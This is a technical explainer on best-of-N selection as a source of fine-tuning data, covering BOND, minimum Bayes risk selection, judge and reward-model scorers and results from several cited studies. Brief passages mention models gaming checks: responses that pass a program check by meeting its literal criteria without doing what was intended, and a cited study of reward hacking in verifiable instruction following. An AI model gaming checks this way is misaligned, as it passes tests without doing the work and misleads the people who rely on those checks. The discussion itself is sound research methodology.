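SFT on the selected responses pulls the student toward P_N, for the same reason that SFT on random samples pulls it toward P_G. A student that learned P_N perfectly would write, in one attempt, responses as good as the generator's best of N but, as Dai and Du note, no better. This ceiling on one round of imitation can be measured before training by scoring the best of N on held-out prompts.

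(The ceiling applies to a student that samples from what it has learned. One that runs at a lower temperature can do somewhat better, since this removes errors it makes only occasionally.)

A model trained on selected samples can fall well short of the ceiling. On 5,000 new reactions, the 8-billion-parameter chemistry model got 28.7% right with one sample and had at least one correct answer among nine samples for 63.8%. Aneesh and colleagues then sampled eight answers to each training reaction and trained the model on the correct ones, which raised its one-sample accuracy to 38.9%. Training therefore closed about 10 points of the 35-point gap between one sample and the best of nine.

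One likely reason is that their scorer compared each answer with the recorded product, which the student doesn't have for a new reaction. The student can still learn to favour the kind of reasoning that tends to end in a correct answer. For the lift note, by contrast, the prompt states the rules, so a student could in principle learn to follow "no commas" every time. Training may therefore recover more of the gap for constraints like these, though the chemistry result doesn't settle that.

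Repeating the procedure can improve the student further. If the student learns P_N perfectly and then generates the samples for a second round, the best of its N samples is equivalent to the best of N² samples from the original model. Two rounds with N = 8 would therefore match one round with N = 64, including its divergence from the original model, while using 16 generations per prompt instead of 64. Real students recover only part of the gain in each round, and any mistakes they learn in the first round carry over into the samples for the second.

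Training on selected responses improves a single sample much more than it improves the best of several. After the round above, the share of new reactions with at least one correct answer among nine samples rose only from 63.8% to 67.4%. Most of the improvement came from the model more often giving correct answers it could already reach. If the finished system will also draw several responses and pick one, the benefits of selecting in training and in use will therefore overlap. For that case, Dai and Du describe inference-aware fine-tuning, which trains the model so that the best of its N samples is good. The responses can then be more varied, because only one of the N has to succeed.

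### Matching the best-of-N distribution directly

With N = 16, SFT on the winners trains on one response per prompt and discards the other fifteen, along with all the scores. The formula for P_N makes it possible to use more of this data, because it gives the target probability of any response whose percentile F(y) can be estimated.

BOND, a method by Sessa and colleagues (2024), does this by minimising a weighted sum of two divergences:

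$$(1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{KL}}(P_N\,\|\,P_\theta)+\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_N)$$

Here P_θ is the student and α sets the balance between the two terms. With α = 0, this is SFT on best-of-N responses. Dai and Du show that the second term is equivalent to reinforcement learning with log F(y) as the reward and a penalty for moving away from the generator. The student generates a response, the method estimates the share of the generator's responses that score lower, and training makes high-percentile responses more likely. Because the reward depends only on this percentile, the range of the reward model's scores doesn't matter, whether it is 0 to 1 or −50 to 50.

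The two divergences lead to different results when the student is too small to match P_N exactly. The first penalises the student for missing any response that the target contains, so the student spreads its probability widely and may give some to responses that fail. The second penalises it for writing responses that are rare in the target, so it avoids failures but may drop some good alternatives. A small student trained by SFT on winning lift notes might learn a mixture of several layouts and still produce an occasional comma. Trained with the second divergence, it might settle on one layout and get it right almost every time.

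*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) discusses BOND alongside two other methods. Variational best-of-N, by Amini and colleagues, estimates the cumulative distribution of the rewards and uses it to update the student. BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, builds its training objective from the best and worst of the N responses, much as DPO uses preference pairs.

Plain SFT has practical advantages over these methods. It produces a fixed data set that someone can read, correct and reuse for another student, and it needs the scorer only once. BOND's second term requires the student to generate responses, and a scorer to score them, throughout training. Direct matching has the same target as plain SFT, P_N, so it can bring the student closer to the ceiling of a single round but cannot raise that ceiling. BOND's iterative version raises it by matching the best-of-N distribution of the latest student in each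 round.

### From answering questions to producing training data

Best-of-N started as a way to improve a model's answers without further training. Beirami and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues and a 2021 paper by Nakano and colleagues on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of web searches. Used this way, the method requires N generations per answer, so serving a million requests with N = 16 takes 16 million generations. Selecting training responses for 10,000 prompts with the same N takes 160,000 generations, after which the student generates only one answer per request.

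Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is an early prominent example of a model trained to imitate best-of-N outputs. Researchers working on reasoning developed the version that trains on every sampled solution that passes a check. Dai and Du give STaR (2022) and RFT as examples. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, many production models are trained through repeated rounds of selection and SFT.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) details the selection procedure for a Tencent model that takes images and text and is meant to control robots. The developers first trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it to generate N = 4 responses per question, each with its reasoning. A response had to reach a minimum score on the task's own measure, such as the overlap between a predicted and a correct bounding box. A language model also checked that the reasoning was coherent, free of repetition and based on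 the image. Finally, the developers favoured questions on which the retained responses agreed. The whole process produced about a million examples.

The report calls the sampling step "best-of-N", although the data come mainly from keeping the responses that pass the filters. An N of 4 is small, but the generator had already been trained with reinforcement learning on similar tasks. At a pass rate of 60%, for instance, at least one of four samples passes 97% of the time.

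The developers used a fresh copy of the pre-trained model as the student instead of continuing to train the generator, which they expected to keep the narrow range of responses it had acquired during reinforcement learning. They ran one round, which they considered sufficient, and followed it with more reinforcement learning. Because the final benchmark scores measure the result of the whole sequence, we can't tell from them how much the selected data contributed.

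### What happens without the filter

Two papers trained models with and without this kind of selection, though neither tested it on instruction following.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) studies programming agents, which edit files and run tools over many steps. The tasks come from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, attempted each task and then scored its own change from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the human developers' change. If the score was below 0.8, the model received written feedback and could revise up to three times. *daVinci-Agency* discarded attempts that still fell short, then fine-tuned GLM-4.6 itself by SFT, once on filtered and once on unfiltered attempts, listing 1,181 queries for each run.

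The model's average score on five benchmarks was 0.405 before any of this training, 0.205 after training on unfiltered attempts, and 0.421 after training on filtered ones. The filter therefore mostly prevented damage. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, training on unfiltered attempts lowered the score from 0.608 to 0.090.

The gain of 0.016 over the original model came entirely from SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where the score rose from 0.062 to 0.169. The SciCode scores in the paper are all multiples of 1/65, so the rise amounts to seven problems. The filtered model scored slightly higher on two of the other four benchmarks and slightly lower on two.

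The damage from unfiltered data is larger than theory suggests, since a model should learn nothing, on average, from its own random samples at temperature 1. But that average is over very many samples, and two passes over roughly a thousand long programming sessions may be too few for the errors to cancel out. The paper attributes the damage to noise in the data but doesn't test this. The filtered attempts also include revised ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selection. It is good evidence against training an agent on its own unchecked work, but it doesn't estimate what choosing among N independent samples would add.

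The chemistry study comes closer to that estimate. Aneesh and colleagues trained two students, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, in three stages. The first stage was SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model, Kimi K3. In the second, each student wrote eight responses per training reaction, a program compared each predicted product with the recorded one, and the student was trained by SFT on the correct responses. The third was DPO on pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. They also ran a version without the second stage.

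| | 8B student | 27B student |
|---|---|---|
| Correct samples on training reactions, before selection | 16.6% | 85.8% |
| Reactions with at least one correct sample in eight | 51.8% | 97.2% |
| Reactions with all eight correct | 0.3% | 65.5% |
| Test accuracy before the selection stage | 31.0% | 79.0% |
| Test accuracy after it | 38.9% | 79.3% |
| Test accuracy after DPO, all three stages | 42.8% | 79.6% |
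| Test accuracy after DPO, selection stage skipped | 37.1% | 78.8% |

Selection alone added 7.9 points for the smaller student (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.3) and 0.3 points for the larger one, which is within the noise. Skipping this stage and going straight to DPO lowered the smaller student's score by 5.7 points and the larger one's by 0.8. The smaller student lost less than 7.9 points because DPO made up for part of the missing stage.

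The pass rates explain most of the difference. After the first stage, the larger student already answered about two-thirds of the training reactions correctly in all eight samples, so training on those answers would mostly repeat what it knew. The second stage therefore gave more weight to reactions it solved only some of the time, and used the recorded product for the 1,108 reactions it never solved. Accuracy still barely changed. The larger student's second stage also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while the smaller student's updated all of its weights, so the two columns differ in more than model size.

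The study also trained each configuration only once, so its confidence intervals leave out the variation between training runs. It included no run on unfiltered samples, so some of the 7.9 points could come from the extra training. The theory predicts that this share would be small, but the programming study is a reason not to assume so.

For the smaller student, sampling 320,000 responses took about 4.2 GPU-hours, while training on the 47,492 responses kept took 46.3. For the larger student, sampling took 37.6 GPU-hours and training took 31.9. The number of generations therefore doesn't predict total compute well when responses are short and the scorer is a simple program.

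A small test can show in advance which of the two students a new project's model resembles. The test draws eight responses for each of a few hundred training prompts and counts the prompts that get both passing and failing responses. In the chemistry study, these made up 51.5% of the reactions for the smaller student and 31.7% for the larger one. If all eight responses pass on nearly every prompt, the student has little left to learn from those prompts, and harder ones are more useful. Selection doesn't help either when all eight fail on nearly every prompt, because there are almost no passing responses to choose from. The smaller student was in that position before its first stage, when it got 1.2% of the test reactions right.

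## Choosing what scores the candidates

The quality of best-of-N data is limited by the scorer that picks the winners. Reliable scorers, such as program checks, tend to work for only some kinds of task, while a language model can grade any response but often grades it incorrectly. The table lists five kinds of scorer, roughly from most to least reliable, and the extra work each requires for a prompt with 12 candidates.

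| Scorer | What it measures | Extra work for 12 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Program check | Whether the response satisfies a rule, a test or a known answer | 12 program runs |
| Reward model | How good people would probably find the response | 12 passes through the model, with no text to generate |
| Language model as judge, without a reference | Another model's opinion of the response | 12 written judgments |
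| Agreement among candidates | How well the response matches the other candidates | 132 comparisons |
| The generator's own likelihood | How probable the generator finds the response | Almost none |

All five score finished responses. Tree search also scores unfinished ones, usually with a value function.

### Program checks and known answers

Checking a rule such as "no commas" takes almost no computation, while checking a program means running it on test cases. A check gives the same result every time, but a response can pass by meeting the literal criteria without doing what was intended, so the quality of the tests matters.

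*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) generates more demanding tests for programming problems. One experiment fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 5,000 programs that passed these tests, 5,000 that failed or 5,000 chosen at random. All three fine-tuned models solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems on the first attempt than the original model. The one trained on passing programs declined the least, and it solved notably more problems when allowed five or ten attempts. As in the *daVinci-Agency* experiment, the filter mainly reduced the loss caused by fine-tuning. Oddly, training on random programs lowered first-attempt results more than training on failing ones, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

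A pass/fail check is also of little use when nearly every candidate passes. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2027), in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, studied a model that reads a customer's purchase history h, writes some reasoning z, and predicts the next purchase. GPT-5.4 wrote five pieces of reasoning for each history. The score was the amount by which the reasoning raised a small model's log-probability for y*, the item the customer actually bought:

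$$\Delta=\log p(y^*\mid h,z)-\log p(y^*\mid h)$$

This turns a known answer into a graded score. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student by SFT on one piece of reasoning per history, then with reinforcement learning. They measured the result by NDCG@10, which is higher when the right item appears nearer the top of a list of ten. Picking one of the five candidates at random gave 0.0587, taking the first with a positive Δ gave 0.0594, and taking the one with the highest Δ gave 0.0746. Since 94% of the candidates had a positive Δ, taking the first of these was almost the same as picking at random.

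The size of this gain is uncertain. Taking the highest Δ among three candidates instead of five gave 0.0614, and a single unselected candidate gave 0.0571. Going from one candidate to three should improve the selected candidate more than going from three to five, yet the second step added three times as much as the first. Variation between training runs may have contributed.

### Reward models and judges

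A reward model processes each response only once, so it needs little enough compute to be practical for a large N. Its scores reflect the preferences in its training data and may not account for an explicit rule. For example, a friendly lift note with four bullet points could outscore a plain one with three.

A judging language model usually writes an explanation and then a grade, which takes much more computation, but developers can change its criteria by rewriting its instructions. Its grades are coarse. If it grades 30 candidates on a scale of 1 to 5, at least six must receive the same grade, and if several share the top grade, the choice among them is arbitrary.

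*Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model with a judge model as the scorer, using five Llama chat models and 30 candidates per MT-Bench question. Choosing the best candidate with Starling-RM-7B, the reward model, raised the average score by 0.34 points over greedy decoding. Choosing with Prometheus-2-7B, a judge of the same size that grades from 1 to 5, raised it by 0.13. The paper suggests that Starling did better because its scores are continuous and because it is better at evaluating chat responses.

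*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a way to get finer scores from a judge by averaging all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, instead of using a single grade. Suppose the most likely grade for two responses is 4, but the judge gives a 5 a probability of 0.4 for one response and 0.1 for the other, with the remaining probability on 4. The average grades are then 4.4 and 4.1, which breaks the tie.

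Judges also make plain mistakes. In *Crowd Comparative Reasoning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o pairs of responses from five benchmarks with known preferences. It chose the better response 73.6% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

They also ran one of the few direct comparisons of scorers for SFT data on general instructions. From four responses per prompt, they trained one student on a random pick and another on the response that won the most pairwise comparisons by GPT-4o. For a third student, GPT-4o compared each response in a pair with the remaining candidates before judging the pair, and used its criticisms from those comparisons as context. Each cell below gives the student's MT-Bench score, then its AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

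| Student | Prompts | Random pick | GPT-4o judge | GPT-4o with the other candidates as context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 (LIMA) | 4.33, 2.9% | 4.28, 2.9% | 4.53, 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 (Tulu 3) | 7.51, 12.8% | 7.56, 19.9% | 7.63, 22.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1,000 (LIMA) | 8.06, 14.5% | 7.91, 14.4% | 8.63, 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 (Tulu 3) | 8.36, 21.4% | 8.46, 22.7% | 8.41, 23.8% |

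With 1,000 prompts, choosing responses with the ordinary judge worked no better than choosing at random. With 10,000, the judge added 7 points on AlpacaEval for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen, while MT-Bench scores barely changed. The two sets of prompts came from different collections, so the number of prompts may not be the only reason for the difference.

The AlpacaEval gains may also be inflated, because the judge that picked the data and the judge in AlpacaEval both belong to the GPT-4 family. A student can score higher by learning that family's preferences. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls using the same judge family for training and evaluation a circular test. It recommends evaluating with an unrelated judge, a held-out set of human judgments or a measure that a program can check.

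### Agreement among candidates

Judges are usually more accurate when they have a good reference answer to compare with, but a new prompt doesn't come with one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection uses the other candidates as stand-ins, or pseudo-references. It keeps the candidate with the highest average score against them:

$$\hat{y}=\underset{y\in\{y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(N)}\}}{\arg\max}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u\big(y,y^{(j)}\big)$$

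The utility u(y, r) is the score of response y with r as the reference. It can be a judge's grade or a simpler measure such as word overlap. The average estimates how well y would score against a response drawn at random from the generator. The formula includes each candidate's score against itself. The example below leaves this score out because it is usually about the same for every candidate.

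Suppose three lift notes all have three bullet points and no commas. Note A says that the lift is out of order, that an engineer is coming on Monday, and that people should use the stairs. Note B gives the fault, the stairs and an apology. Note C gives the fault, promises a repair by noon and invents a phone number. A judge grades each note from 1 to 5 against each of the others:

| Note | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
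|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| B | 5 | – | 3 | 4.0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | – | 2.5 |

MBR keeps note B, which has the most in common with the others. Note C scores poorly because neither of the other notes contains its promise or phone number.

Averaging makes the choice less sensitive to single mistakes. A judge without a reference might overrate note C for its detail, giving it a 5 and the other two a 4, and best-of-N would then keep C. If the judge makes a similar mistake under MBR and gives C a 5 against B instead of a 3, C's average rises only to 3.5 and B still wins. If the errors are independent with standard deviation s, the average of N − 1 scores has a standard error of s/√(N − 1), or about 0.3s for 12 candidates. Errors that recur in every comparison, such as a preference for long responses, don't average out.

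Wu and colleagues tested six judges on MT-Bench, using each for both MBR and best-of-N selection, and MBR scored higher with every judge. The difference was largest with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, where MBR gained 0.41 points over greedy decoding and best-of-N gained 0.06. They suggest that averaging the scores helps and that judges are more accurate when given a reference, but they don't separate the two effects.

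Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that repeated judgments and comparisons with other responses both make a judge more accurate. Asking GPT-4o the same question 16 times and taking the majority verdict raised its average accuracy from 73.6% to 76.7%. Giving it 16 comparisons with other responses as context raised it to 80.3%, so the other responses provided information that repetition did not.

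The drawback of MBR is the number of comparisons. It scores each candidate against every other, which takes N(N − 1) comparisons per prompt, or 132 for 12 candidates and 870 for 30. For 3,000 prompts with 12 candidates each, MBR takes 396,000 judgments and best-of-N takes 36,000. Scoring each candidate against only four randomly chosen others would reduce the 132 comparisons to 48 but raise the error from about 0.3s to about 0.5s.

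*LLM-as-a-Verifier* uses another shortcut for judges that compare two responses directly. It first arranges the candidates in a ring and compares only neighbours, so each appears once in first position and once in second. On average, this cancels out a judge's bias toward one position. It then uses the remaining comparisons on the leading candidates.

MBR fails when most candidates share a mistake. About 70% of the lift notes break a constraint, so a word-overlap measure would tend to favour a note that resembles the faulty ones. A judge that is also given the prompt may detect the comma, but using a program to remove the failing notes first is safer.

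### MBR and best-of-N as sources of training data

Wu and colleagues ran their main test of MBR without training on five Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled 30 candidates per prompt at temperature 0.3 and used GPT-4o to evaluate the chosen responses. The table shows the change from greedy decoding, averaged over the five models. The AlpacaEval results use length-controlled win rates.

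| How the response was chosen | AlpacaEval 2 (points) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, ten beams | −0.5 | −0.09 |
| Longest candidate | −3.5 | −0.04 |
| Best-of-N, Prometheus | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR, word overlap (ROUGE-1) | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR, similarity of text embeddings (SFR-Embedder) | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| MBR, Prometheus | +3.6 | +0.28 |

With the same judge, MBR gained about twice as much as best-of-N. But part of each gain may come from moving away from greedy decoding. On the only two models tested with a single unscored sample, drawn with a top-p cut-off of 0.5, that method gained 1.5 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 2.1 for best-of-N.

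For Llama-2-70B, the results levelled off at around 20 candidates and improved with temperature up to 1.0, so the main temperature setting of 0.3 was probably not the best. Universal self-consistency takes less compute: a model is given all 30 candidates in one prompt and picks the most consistent. It gained 2.4 points on two Llama-3.1 models, compared with 4.9 for MBR.

Four volunteers checked some of the results on 60 prompts per comparison. For Llama-2-70B, they preferred the MBR response 18 times and the greedy one 10 times, with 32 draws. For best-of-N, the count was 13 to 11 with 36 draws. These numbers agree with the automatic scores but are too small to establish the difference.

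Wu and colleagues first trained Llama-2 base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters by SFT on 3,000 responses from GPT-3.5. Each model then generated 12 candidates for each of 3,000 new prompts, and Prometheus scored them either by MBR or without a reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates for each prompt formed a pair for DPO. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of this, each with new prompts and candidates from the latest model. They also ran three rounds of SFT on the 7B model, using only the candidates that scored highest under MBR.

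| Model | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.2 | 8.2 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Starting model, MBR over 30 samples for each answer | 10.0 | 13.6 | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| SFT on 12,000 GPT-3.5 responses | 6.4 | 9.4 | 5.55 | 6.26 |
| Three rounds of DPO, best-of-N pairs | 6.4 | 12.8 | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| Three rounds of DPO, MBR pairs | 8.9 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |
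| Three rounds of SFT, MBR winners | 6.5 | – | 5.51 | – |

All models except the one in the second row answered with greedy decoding, and the MT-Bench scores cover only the first turn. MBR pairs worked better than best-of-N pairs for both model sizes. The volunteers again agreed, preferring the 13B model trained on MBR pairs to the starting model 28 times to 6, and the one trained on best-of-N pairs to the starting model 20 times to 7.

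The choice of training method mattered at least as much as the scorer. For the 7B model, SFT on MBR winners raised AlpacaEval from 5.2 to 6.5, while DPO on pairs from the same procedure raised it to 8.9. SFT on MBR winners therefore did about as well as DPO on best-of-N pairs. It recovered 27% of the gain that the starting model got from choosing each answer by MBR, and DPO recovered 77%. (These shares are rough, because the training data came from 12 candidates per prompt and the answers from 30.)

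DPO has an advantage here because it also trains on the worst candidate, so it can push the model further towards what separates good responses from bad ones, whereas SFT only imitates the best candidates. The 13B model trained with DPO on MBR pairs scored 15.3, above the starting model's 13.6 with MBR. But the DPO models trained on MBR pairs also wrote longer responses after every round, and the length correction may not fully remove the effect of this on their scores.

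Neither the main tables nor the appendices include results for SFT on best-of-N winners or on the model's own greedy responses. It is therefore unclear how well SFT on best-of-N winners would work, or how much of the 1.3-point SFT gain came from MBR and how much from further training.

The appendices cover training with two other scorers. Word overlap worked poorly, although it had helped when choosing answers. After three rounds of DPO with it, the 7B model scored only 5.4 on AlpacaEval, up from 5.2. A general chat model worked about as well as the specialist judge, Prometheus. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct scoring the candidates, a Llama-3-8B student rose from 6.70 to 7.52 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.55 with Prometheus.

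### The missing SFT comparison, in translation

Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, had already made this comparison for translation, with a 375-million-parameter translation model as the student. They sampled 256 translations of each sentence and chose one using either MBR or best-of-N. For MBR they used BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. For best-of-N they used a quality estimation (QE) metric, which scores a translation using only the source sentence, much as a reward model scores a response using the prompt. They also trained on the generator's most likely output, from beam search or greedy decoding.

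The table gives English-German results on COMET-20, a metric that played no part in the selection.

| Generator | Student before this training | Most likely output | Best-of-N with QE | MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student, 30,000 sentences | 57.79 | 57.08 | 59.63 | 58.02 |
| The student after SFT on human translations, 200,000 sentences | 60.95 | 60.06 | 61.11 | 61.49 |
| PaLM 2, 200,000 sentences | 60.95 | 61.61 | 62.35 | 63.62 |

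The student got worse both times when trained on its own beam-search output, but improved when trained on selected output. With PaLM 2, a much stronger generator, even greedy output improved the student by 0.66 points, while MBR output improved it by 2.67. In this experiment, selection therefore helped more than changing the generator alone. Nine professional translators checked five of the systems, including two QE-trained students, and ranked them in the same order as COMET-20.

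MBR did worse than QE with the weakest generator but overtook it as the generator improved. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that samples from a weak model are poor substitutes for a real reference. This is a reason to prefer a reward model for self-training with a small student, but it conflicts with the instruction-following results, where MBR beat best-of-N even for the 7B model. The reference-free scorers differ in that the QE metric was about as accurate as BLEURT on human-rated translations, whereas Prometheus is probably weaker without a reference than with one.

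Higher-scoring training data did not reliably produce a higher-scoring student. On the test set, PaLM 2's greedy translations scored 63.23 and its QE-selected translations scored 60.86, but the QE-selected data produced the better student.

They also tested how the student should write its answers after training:

| Student trained on PaLM 2 output | Beam search | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
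| Best-of-N with QE | 62.35 | 62.52 | 56.22 |
| MBR | 63.62 | 62.65 | 58.92 |

Sampling lost about 4 to 6 points, even though it excluded tokens with probability below 0.02. This loss is larger than any difference between the scorers, so a comparison of training data should use the same decoding method for every student. The loss also suggests that SFT on winners makes a good response the most likely one while leaving much of the probability on worse ones.

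Using the same scorer to select both the training data and the final answers worked badly. The student trained on its own MBR output for 30,000 sentences scored 58.02 with beam search, 55.21 when MBR with the same metric selected its answers, and 60.03 when the QE metric selected them. A system that generates several answers and selects one should therefore probably use a different scorer from the one that selected its training data.

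Some of the other results support using less compute. With QE, selecting from 256 candidates produced no better a student than selecting from 32. A second round of QE selection and SFT lowered the score from 59.63 to 58.06, so repeating best-of-N did not bring the benefit that theory predicts. MBR scoring of 200,000 sentences took 5.1 hours on 5,000 specialised chips, while QE scoring took 7.3 hours on 32 older ones, or about 1/109 as many chip-hours per sentence.

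### The generator's own likelihood

The generator computes the probability of every token it writes, so the log-probability of the whole response is a nearly free score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse what happens when a model trains on the responses that score highest by its own standard. They call this sharpening. Most of their theory takes the log-probability as the score:

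$$r(y\mid x)=\log P_G(y\mid x)$$

The SFT version uses this score for best-of-N selection, then trains the student on the selected responses. With enough samples and prompts, the student learns to write y*, the generator's most likely response.

The model could improve without new information by learning the results of a search. Huang and colleagues point out that a response's likelihood is easy to compute, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so an efficient method that works for every model is unlikely to exist. Sampling many responses and comparing their likelihoods is a search that takes a lot of computation, and training on the results lets the student reach them in one attempt.

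Sharpening can stop once the student gives y* a probability above one half, because greedy decoding is then certain to find it. At every step, the responses that continue along y* hold more than half of the total probability, so the next token of y* must be the most probable one.

The difficulty is finding y* in the first place. A response with probability q appears about once in every 1/q samples. They define the coverage coefficient as the average of this number over prompts:

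$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{P_G(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose we want the student to give y* a probability of at least 1 − δ. With n prompts and N = N* log(2/δ) samples for each, the share of prompts on which it falls short is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{n}+\frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{N^*}$$

where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce and ρ is the probability that the bound fails. More prompts reduce the first term and more samples per prompt reduce the second. If y* has a probability of 1% on every prompt, C_cov is 100, and getting the second term down to 0.1 takes an N* of 1,000.

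Long responses are much harder, because a 100-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token would appear only about once in 38,000 samples. Huang and colleagues therefore also analyse a weaker goal, in which the student learns responses that are nearly as likely as y*. They prove that any method limited to sampling and computing likelihoods needs a number of samples that grows with C_cov. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this under further assumptions about the model.

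In one set of experiments, picking the most likely of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding across six tasks and seven models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one model's correct answers tended to have higher likelihoods than its wrong ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the selected samples also improved performance in the cases tested.

These gains were on reasoning tasks. The evidence from open-ended requests and translation is less encouraging, but it is indirect, because those experiments tested beam search and not best-of-N with likelihood. Beam search also favours likely responses. It lowered the Llama models' AlpacaEval scores by 0.5 points on average, and SFT on its output made the translation student worse.

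Likelihood also favours short responses, and it can't distinguish a common mistake from a correct answer. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) treats a related score, the student's log-probability for a response that another model wrote, as a measure of how well a correct response suits the student.

### Combining a check with a ranking

When a prompt has both checkable rules and less definite requirements, a program can remove the responses that break a rule, and a reward model, a judge or MBR can then rank the rest. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests a similar combination in reinforcement learning. A response that passed the program's check got a bonus if a judge also scored it above the judge's average on the training data.

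The judge's bonus generally produced higher response quality than CALIF, the paper's method, which uses no judge. But CALIF did better on 10 of 11 measures for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B. The quality measure used the same prompt as the judge's bonus, so it favoured the models trained with that bonus. The result may not carry over to SFT, where the judge ranks a fixed set of responses and the student can't keep adapting to the judge.

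Running the check first also greatly reduces the number of comparisons MBR needs. If each of 12 lift notes passes with probability 0.3, MBR makes an average of 12 × 11 × 0.3², or about 12, comparisons instead of 132. However, about a quarter of such prompts would have two or fewer passing notes, too few to show a consensus. For those prompts, a reward model is the more practical way to choose.

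## Which of the good responses to keep, and how many

Suppose the generator writes twelve lift notes and four of them pass every check. There are several ways to choose among the four:

- keep only the one with the highest score;
- keep all four;
- keep a varied subset, for instance by dropping any note that nearly repeats another;
- keep the note that the student finds most natural, meaning the one to which it gives the highest probability before training.

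Keeping all four good responses instead of one gives four times as much training text from the same sampling, and it trains the student on several acceptable wordings. But it takes four times the training compute.

### One response per prompt or several

*SarcasmReasoner* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these data sets on a narrow task, deciding whether a speaker in a video clip is being sarcastic. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote an analysis of each clip and a verdict, and a 7-billion-parameter student trained on the analyses that reached the right verdict. The "Greedy" data set has one analysis per clip, from greedy decoding. The other two draw on eight samples per clip. "Best-of-8" keeps the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the generator, among those with the right verdict. "Diverse-8" keeps every sample with the right verdict, without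 checking how varied they are. The table gives the students' F1 scores, averaged over the sarcastic and sincere classes.

| | Greedy | Best-of-8 | Diverse-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English clips: training examples | 550 | 757 | 4,447 |
| Share of training clips included | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| F1 after SFT | 68.5 | 63.6 | 69.1 |
| F1 after SFT and reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 68.9 | 70.2 |
| Chinese clips: training examples | 1,212 | 1,669 | 9,616 |
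| Share of training clips included | 64% | 88% | 88% |
| F1 after SFT | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| F1 after SFT and reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 70.9 | 75.9 |

Diverse-8 came first every time, but it had about eight times as many examples as the greedy data, so its lead may come from quantity rather than variety. The tests were also small. After SFT, its 0.6-point lead over the greedy data in English amounts to about one of the 181 test clips. Li and colleagues also trained each student only once.

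We can't conclude much about best-of-N in general from the poor English result for best-of-8, because the generator's own likelihood is a weak scorer. A correct verdict is also weak evidence of a sound analysis when there are only two possible verdicts, since random guessing would get at least one of eight attempts right 99.6% of the time. The generator got most of the clips that best-of-8 adds wrong with greedy decoding, so some of the added analyses probably reached the right verdict by luck.

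A fairer test of variety holds the number of examples fixed. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) did this in *OpenThoughts*, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Every SFT run used 31,600 examples, with 1, 4 or 16 answers per question, so the runs with 16 answers covered only about 2,000 different questions. The table shows the results for science questions, with exact duplicates removed.

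| Answers per question | Average of eight tests | Science tests only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 35.8 | 49.6 |
| 16 | 36.2 | 49.7 |

The standard errors are about 0.5 for the overall average and up to 1.2 for the science tests, so the safe conclusion is that using a sixteenth as many questions did no harm. In mathematics, four answers per question worked best and 16 came second. For code, the settings gave similar results. Guha and colleagues chose 16 answers per question for their final data set of 1.2 million examples because this let them build a much larger set from the same questions.

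Their answers contain long reasoning, and a second solution to a problem can take a quite different route. Four passing lift notes would share most of their words, so keeping all four probably helps less.

### More prompts or more responses

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares the value of extra prompts with that of extra responses. The developers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on seven data sets of DeepSeek-R1 responses, from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. They then fitted the average score z on mathematics and programming tests to the number of prompts x and responses per prompt y:

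$$z=a\log_2 x+b\log_2 y+c$$

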